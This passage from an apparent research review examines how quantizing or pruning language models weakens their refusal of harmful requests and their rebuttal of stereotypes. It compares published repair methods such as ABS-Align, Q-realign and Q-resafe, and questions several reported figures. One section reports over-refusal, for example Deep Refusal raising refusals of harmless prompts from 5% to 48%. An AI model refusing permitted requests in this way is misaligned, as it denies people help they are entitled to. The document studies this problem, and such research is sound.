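| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 5.2 → 5.4 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3-bit | 6.4 → 31.0 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
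| Gemma-2-9B | 3-bit | 7.7 → 11.7 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 6.5 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou present Mistral as their main example of silent damage because it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Their own refusal rates weaken this example, since Mistral refused 328 of the 520 requests with the original cache and 322 with the 4-bit one. It lost about 50 refusals but must have gained about 44, so its overall refusal rate fell by little more than one percentage point. Kaya's control shows why counting only lost refusals can mislead.

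Qwen's text had probably stopped making sense, since the classifier also counted 97% of its replies to harmless questions as refusals, up from 5%. The other models provide better evidence. DeepSeek's refusal rate fell by about half with a 3-bit cache, although an engineer would have noticed a problem from the rise in perplexity. Llama refused slightly more requests than before, even though its perplexity rose nearly fivefold.

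The models differ partly in where the information needed for refusal is stored. Quantizing only the first layer's cache to 3 bits reversed 69% of Qwen's refusals on a smaller set of requests. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each reversed more than 10% of refusals when only that layer's cache was quantized. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue that refusal often depends on small values in the cache, which lose precision when they share a quantization scale with a few very large ones.

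An 8-bit cache is usually safe, but its number format matters. With 8-bit whole numbers, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals. In vLLM, a program that companies use to run models for many users, the model lost 7.1% with one 8-bit floating-point format and 30.3% with a less precise one.

### What refusal tests say about implicit hate

Refusal can prevent implicit hate when a user openly asks for it, for example by requesting a joke that demeans a minority without naming the group. A build that refuses fewer harmful requests overall might also write more such jokes, but none of these experiments measured that. Kaya reports no separate results for hate speech, and the 19-request set has no hate speech category.

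Implicit hate also often appears without any harmful request. A user may ask for advice about new neighbours, or for the next paragraph of an article that opens with a stereotype. A good response is often a correction, which a refusal test would not count. In Ferrara's experiment, the original Qwen model challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its continuations, but it explicitly declined to continue in only 26.1%. For Gemma, the figures were 63.4% and 10.6%.

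Ferrara also ran standard refusal tests on the 1-bit Bonsai model and the 2-bit Gemma build, both of which rebutted stereotypes about 28 points less often than the original models. Refusals of harmful requests fell by less than 3 points in Bonsai and by 5.7 points in Gemma, so someone who checked only refusals would have missed most of the change. A build like Kaya's 4-bit Llama could also refuse more harmful requests and still repeat stereotypes in replies to ordinary ones.

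It may also matter whether quantization damages a model's ability to recognise harm or only its habit of refusing. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, try to separate the two. They examine a model's activations just before it starts to reply and count the words related to danger or refusal that it is ready to use. They measure how reliably this count is higher for dangerous prompts than for harmless ones that sound alarming. If a quantized model still separates the prompts but complies anyway, it has lost only the habit of refusing. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested openly dangerous requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. When harm is only insinuated, even the original model may not recognise it, so there may be no refusal for quantization to remove.

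The limited evidence on stereotypes in free text is more reassuring at 4 bits than the refusal results. Ferrara found little change in rebuttals at 4.0 bits per weight and above. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) also found no general increase in stereotyping with 4-bit weights, and its quantized 32-billion-parameter model went along with weak stereotypes about countries 4.4 points less often than the original. Neither study measured implicit hate directly, and the Llama and Qwen2.5 models in Kaya's study were about a tenth of the size of the 32-billion-parameter model.

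## Methods that protect or restore safety in compressed models

If a compressed model refuses too few harmful requests or repeats too many stereotypes, a developer can compress the original model another way. Researchers have also designed methods that prepare the model before compression, guide the compression or repair the model afterwards. Most of these methods aim to preserve refusal of harmful requests, and researchers have also tested a few for their effects on stereotypes or toxicity.

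### Before compression: spreading safety across the network

Refusal often depends on a small part of a model, so damage to that part can remove it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, train models to refuse without relying on that part. Their method, ABS-Align, starts with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests:

1. Run pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, through the model. Select the 5% or so of neurons whose activations differ most. These are the safety neurons.
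2. Switch off the fifth of them that matter most.
3. Train the rest of the model with DPO, using safe answers as the preferred ones.
4. Switch off another fifth every 200 training steps.
5. Switch all of them back on after training.

The training data are 1,000 preference pairs, plus up to 1,000 ordinary examples that help the model keep its other abilities. DPO also needs a second, unchanged copy of the model in memory.

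To test the trained models, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko searched them again for safety neurons and removed the ones they found. A classifier rated each answer to a harmful request from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (specific, convincing help). The table also shows how often the intact models complied with reworded harmful requests and how often they refused harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python program".

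| Model | Harm score, safety neurons removed | Compliance, reworded requests | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 42% → 13% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48% → 18% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53% → 33% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 69% → 27% | 3% → 1% |

Extra safety training explains only part of the improvement. With the same training but no neurons switched off, Gemma's harm score fell to 0.52. Switching off all the safety neurons at once brought it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually brought it to 0.23.

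Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test ABS-Align on quantized models or models pruned to save memory. Their test was harsher than ordinary pruning in one way, because it targeted safety neurons. But ordinary pruning and quantization change weights throughout the model, including those that ABS-Align adjusted to produce refusals, so it is unclear how much the method would help a compressed model.

### During quantization: keeping critical weights exact

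Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, quantize only some of a model's weights. They give each weight a criticality score:

score = (I_fair − β × I_wiki) + (I_safe − β × I_instr)

Each I is the average squared gradient over 128 examples, which measures how strongly the model's error on those examples reacts to a small change in the weight. I_fair uses pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from StereoSet, and I_safe uses harmful requests from AdvBench. I_wiki and I_instr measure general ability, using Wikipedia text and ordinary instructions. The constant β is normally 1.

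Suppose a model has three weights and the method keeps two of them at 16 bits:

| Weight | I_fair | I_wiki | I_safe | I_instr | Score | Stored at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | −3 − 3 = −6 | 4 bits |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 16 bits |
| C | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 16 bits |

Weight A matters more for safety than weight B does (3 against 2), but the method rounds A because A matters even more for general ability. Rounding weights like A could therefore still damage safety.

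The method requires gradients on four small datasets but no training. The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first two rows give the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer, so lower is better. The other rows give the share of harmful requests in three languages that received a safe answer.

| Test | Original | 8-bit floating point | 4-bit AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
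| Do-Not-Answer, harmful | 6.1% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| MultiJail English, safe | 83.3% | 82.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| MultiJail Korean, safe | 15.2% | 14.6% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| MultiJail Arabic, safe | 31.9% | 30.4% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

Plain AWQ had done no damage that needed repair on the first two tests. In Korean and Arabic, the protected build was more than 50 points safer than the original. Keeping some weights at their original values cannot explain a gain that large over the original. Either rounding the other weights changed the model's behaviour, or something else differed between the tests.

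Stereotyping changed little. The original Llama preferred the stereotyped continuation in 49.8% of StereoSet items, compared with 50.4% for plain AWQ and 50.0% for the protected build.

The protected build is also much larger than a 4-bit model. It keeps 60% of its weights at 16 bits, so the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. With only 20% at 16 bits, the average drops to 6.4. That smaller build still gave fewer harmful answers than the original on both English tests, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

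### During quantization: staying close to the aligned model

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, quantize both weights and activations to 4 bits. Like SmoothQuant, their method transforms weights and activations before rounding so that they lose less precision. It chooses the transformation by comparing the quantized model with the aligned chat model and with the pretrained base model from which developers made it:

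loss = KL(aligned, quantized) − α × KL(base, quantized)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are, and it is 0 when they are identical. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one, and the second pushes it away from the base model. The constant α is 0.75.

Suppose a reply can begin with a refusal or with compliance, and that the aligned model refuses with probability 0.8 and the base model with probability 0.3.

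| Quantized model's probability of refusing | First KL | Second KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.339 | −0.23 |
| 0.8, an exact copy | 0 | 0.583 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 1.033 | −0.73 |

The loss is lowest for the model that refuses more often than the aligned one, so this method can favour a model that exaggerates the aligned model's behaviour over one that matches it. Applying the loss too strongly can also ruin the model. When Wee and colleagues set α to 1 and applied the loss to the whole vocabulary, perplexity rose above 69,000. Their final version avoids this by comparing only 500 tokens in each term of the loss. For the second term, these are the tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most.

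The method needs both models and 128 passages from Wikipedia, but no safety data. For Llama 2 7B, it took about 26 minutes on one data-centre GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the method it extends. The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model recognises unsafe content and behaviour.

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
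| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The gain for Llama 3.1 is probably smaller than it looks. Wee and colleagues tried five values of α and chose the best one on the same test they used to measure success, which tends to overstate the result. The other four values gave between 58.1% and 59.0%. In the unfairness and bias category, which is closest to implicit hate, Llama 3.1 scored 70.9% originally, 68.5% with OSTQuant and 69.4% with the contrastive loss.

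### During quantization: separating harmful inputs from harmless ones

Fine-tuning on new data can weaken refusal before any compression takes place. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the quantization step to repair that damage:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the aligned model from before the fine-tuning. For each layer, train a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of activation with a boundary.
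2. Quantize the fine-tuned model layer by layer, adjusting how the software scales and clips the numbers.
3. For harmless prompts, choose settings that keep each layer's output close to its value before rounding.
4. For harmful prompts, choose settings that move the activations further onto the harmful side of the boundary.

The fourth step minimises log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the classifier's score, which is positive on the harmful side. An activation with a score of −1 is on the wrong side and has a loss of 1.31. Moving it to a score of +2 cuts the loss to 0.13. The repaired model can then recognise the prompt as harmful again and refuse it.

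Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples. Q-realign then reduced the model's harmful score on AdvBench requests from 44.2 to 8.7, where lower is safer. The score fell from 67.1 to 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4 to 5.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy on a knowledge test dropped only from 48.3% to 47.8%. Q-realign took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory, compared with 14.5 hours and 28 GB for the fine-tuning.

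These builds used 8 bits for weights and activations, and the method reversed damage from fine-tuning. It may not offset the larger rounding errors at 4 or 3 bits. The third step can also preserve implicit hate. If a prompt that invites a stereotype counts as harmless, the method keeps any prejudice in the model's response.

### During pruning: reserving channels for safety

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, add a safety check to Probe Pruning. Probe Pruning chooses which parts of the network to skip for each batch of prompts, so it saves computation, but the full model has to stay in memory. The parts are channels, each of which carries one of the values passed between layers. The protected version works as follows:

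1. Before use, record how active each channel is on general text, on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts.
2. For each new batch, run a small sample of the tokens through a few layers.
3. Check whether the channel activity is closer to the harmful pattern or the harmless one.
4. If it is closer to the harmful pattern, reserve 30% of the channels for those most active on harmful prompts, and fill the remaining places by the usual pruning score. Otherwise, prune as usual.
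5. Run the batch through the channels that remain.

The printed formula for the third step has the opposite sign from the description, which is probably a misprint. The method needs no training and keeps the same number of channels as ordinary Probe Pruning.

Patel and colleagues measured how often each pruned model matched the unpruned one in refusing or answering a prompt. With 30% pruning, switching from the ordinary method to the safety-preserving one raised agreement from 62% to 74% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 82% to 86% for Qwen2.5-14B. Some figures are uncertain because the paper's text gives 57.5% for the ordinary method on Llama, while its table gives 62.4%.

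They also scored the outputs with Perspective. For Llama-2-7B-chat, average toxicity peaked at 0.044 when ordinary Probe Pruning removed 20% of the channels. With protection, it stayed near 0.0075, the level of the unpruned model. For Qwen2.5-14B, toxicity peaked at 0.08 without protection and stayed below 0.02 with it.

Part of this difference may come from polite refusals, which have almost no toxicity. The protected model refused more often, so its average would fall even if its other answers were just as toxic. Toxicity fell again at higher pruning ratios, and Patel and colleagues warn that pruning may have made the text flatter and less coherent.

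### After quantization: repairing the build

Q-resafe works on a build that someone has already quantized, and uses the original model as a teacher:

1. Give the same prompts to both models.
2. Label the original model's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as rejected.
3. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient and ignoring the sign. Select the top 60%.
4. Train a correction to the selected weights with DPO, and repeat the scoring every 1,000 steps.
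5. Round the correction to the build's own precision and add it to the weights.

No one has to write or label any answers. *Q-resafe* reports the following results for a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| Weights updated | Compliance with harmful requests | GPU hours | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
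| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The method updates only selected weights to preserve the model's usefulness. In the paper's results, though, updating every weight gave the best helpfulness and safety, so the selection mainly saved time. The original model's helpfulness was 6.65, so the training seems to have taught the compressed model something new as well as restoring what it had lost.

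At 3 bits, compliance was 5.9% after repair and between 25% and 67% with four ordinary quantization methods. At 2 bits, it was 12.4% after repair and between 37% and 82% with those four methods.

One of the safety losses that motivated Q-resafe looks larger than it was. The paper contrasts 42.4% compliance with harmful requests for a 4-bit AWQ model with 0.3% for the original model, but the 42.4% was measured with altered sampling settings, under which the original complied with 25.1% of requests. For AWQ, the researchers skipped Q-resafe's training and kept the selected weights at 16 bits, which reduced compliance to 25.0%. If they kept the default 60% of weights at 16 bits, the "4-bit" model averaged about 11 bits per weight.

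Al Hakim and colleagues compared their own score for identifying critical weights with the one from Q-resafe on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 20% of the weights at 16 bits. The Q-resafe score led to fewer harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer (3.4% against 4.8%) but more on HEx-PHI (9.3% against 6.7%). Two reasonable definitions of a critical weight can therefore protect a model against different requests.

### How the tests compare

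| Method | Models | Compression tested | What the main tests measured | Implicit hate or ToxiGen tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS-Align | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B | None, only deliberate removal of safety neurons | Harmful requests, over-refusal | No |
| Critical weight protection | Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 4 bits, with 20% to 60% of weights at 16 | Stereotypes, toxicity detection, harmful requests | No |
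| Contrastive loss | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B | 4-bit weights and activations | Multiple-choice safety, harmful requests | No |
| Q-realign | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B | 8-bit weights and activations | Harmful requests | No |
| Protected Probe Pruning | Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 3 12B | Pruning of channels, mostly up to 30% | Refusal, toxicity | No |
| Q-resafe | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B | 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits | Harmful requests | No |

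The results before and after treatment do not show which method is best, because each team used different models, requests and judges.

### What the safety data leave out

A method can protect only the behaviour that its data elicit. AdvBench, which several of these teams used, contains 520 instructions that openly ask for content such as threats, discrimination and cybercrime. The weights that matter for refusing such instructions may differ from those a model needs to challenge a stereotype in an ordinary question. StereoSet is closer to implicit hate, but its short sentence pairs do not show how a model responds to insinuation.

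Q-resafe doesn't need people to pick the preferred answers, but it inherits the original model's faults. If the original model continues an article with a subtle stereotype and the quantized model corrects it, the procedure labels the stereotyped continuation as preferred. To protect against implicit hate, developers could use prompts that contain insinuations and have people choose the better answer. They would then need to test the resulting model on a different dataset.

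Unsuitable data can also reduce safety. Q-resafe tested AQLM, a quantization method that trains the model on example conversations. The 4-bit version of Llama 2 complied with 18.5% of harmful requests when trained on ten harmless examples and 77.4% when trained on ten harmful ones.

### Over-refusal and newer models

Any method that strengthens refusal could also make a model refuse harmless requests, including questions about racism from the people it affects. Deep Refusal, for example, raised refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 48% on Llama 3 8B. Its competitor ABS-Align did well on this measure, but at least two of its four models had trained on 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 test prompts.

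Q-resafe and Q-realign rely on general tests of helpfulness or knowledge, which contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. A compressed model could keep its score on those tests and still refuse to explain what a slur means. Testing for over-refusal is most important with the contrastive loss, which can reward a compressed model for refusing more than the original model does.

The results also may not carry over to current models. Four of the six methods were tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which dates from 2023, and no test included a model with more than 14 billion weights. The benefit varied even among these models. The contrastive loss added 2.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.3 for Qwen2 7B. Some newer models may have little safety damage to repair at moderate compression, as with Qwen3.6 at about 4 bits in Ferrara's tests.

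### Using 8 bits, another format or a filter

Simpler options often take less work than the protected builds, and some need less memory. The table shows the memory needed for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Option | Bits per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Critical weight protection, 60% at 16 bits | 11.2 | 9.8 GB |
| 8-bit build | 8.5 | 7.4 GB |
| 4-bit build and a filter with 1 billion weights | 4.5 and 16 | 5.9 GB |
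| 4-bit build | 4.5 | 3.9 GB |

An 8-bit build is the obvious alternative to critical weight protection, because it is smaller and requires no safety data. Al Hakim and colleagues found that two 8-bit formats stayed close to the original models on most tests, as Kaya's 8-bit builds did. *Q-resafe*, however, reports that compliance rose from 25.1% to 39.1% in an 8-bit AWQ build of Llama 2. A nearly exact copy should not change that much, so different test conditions may be partly responsible.

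Some 8-bit methods are unsafe to use without testing. SmoothQuant at 8 bits made Gemma 7B produce only invalid or irrelevant text, which a classifier rated as 100% harmful. A developer would notice this failure after reading a few replies.

If an 8-bit model takes too much memory, trying another 4-bit format takes less work than training a repair, and Kaya's tests showed that formats can affect the same model very differently. The developer would still have to test each compressed version against the original.

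An external filter avoids the need to repair the model, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko object that filters add work to every request and leave the model unchanged, so harmful text gets through whenever the filter fails. A filter as small as Llama Guard 3-1B is too inaccurate at detecting implicit hate. Jasper is more accurate but would add 4 GB at 16 bits, making a 4-bit model with this filter slightly larger than an 8-bit model without one.
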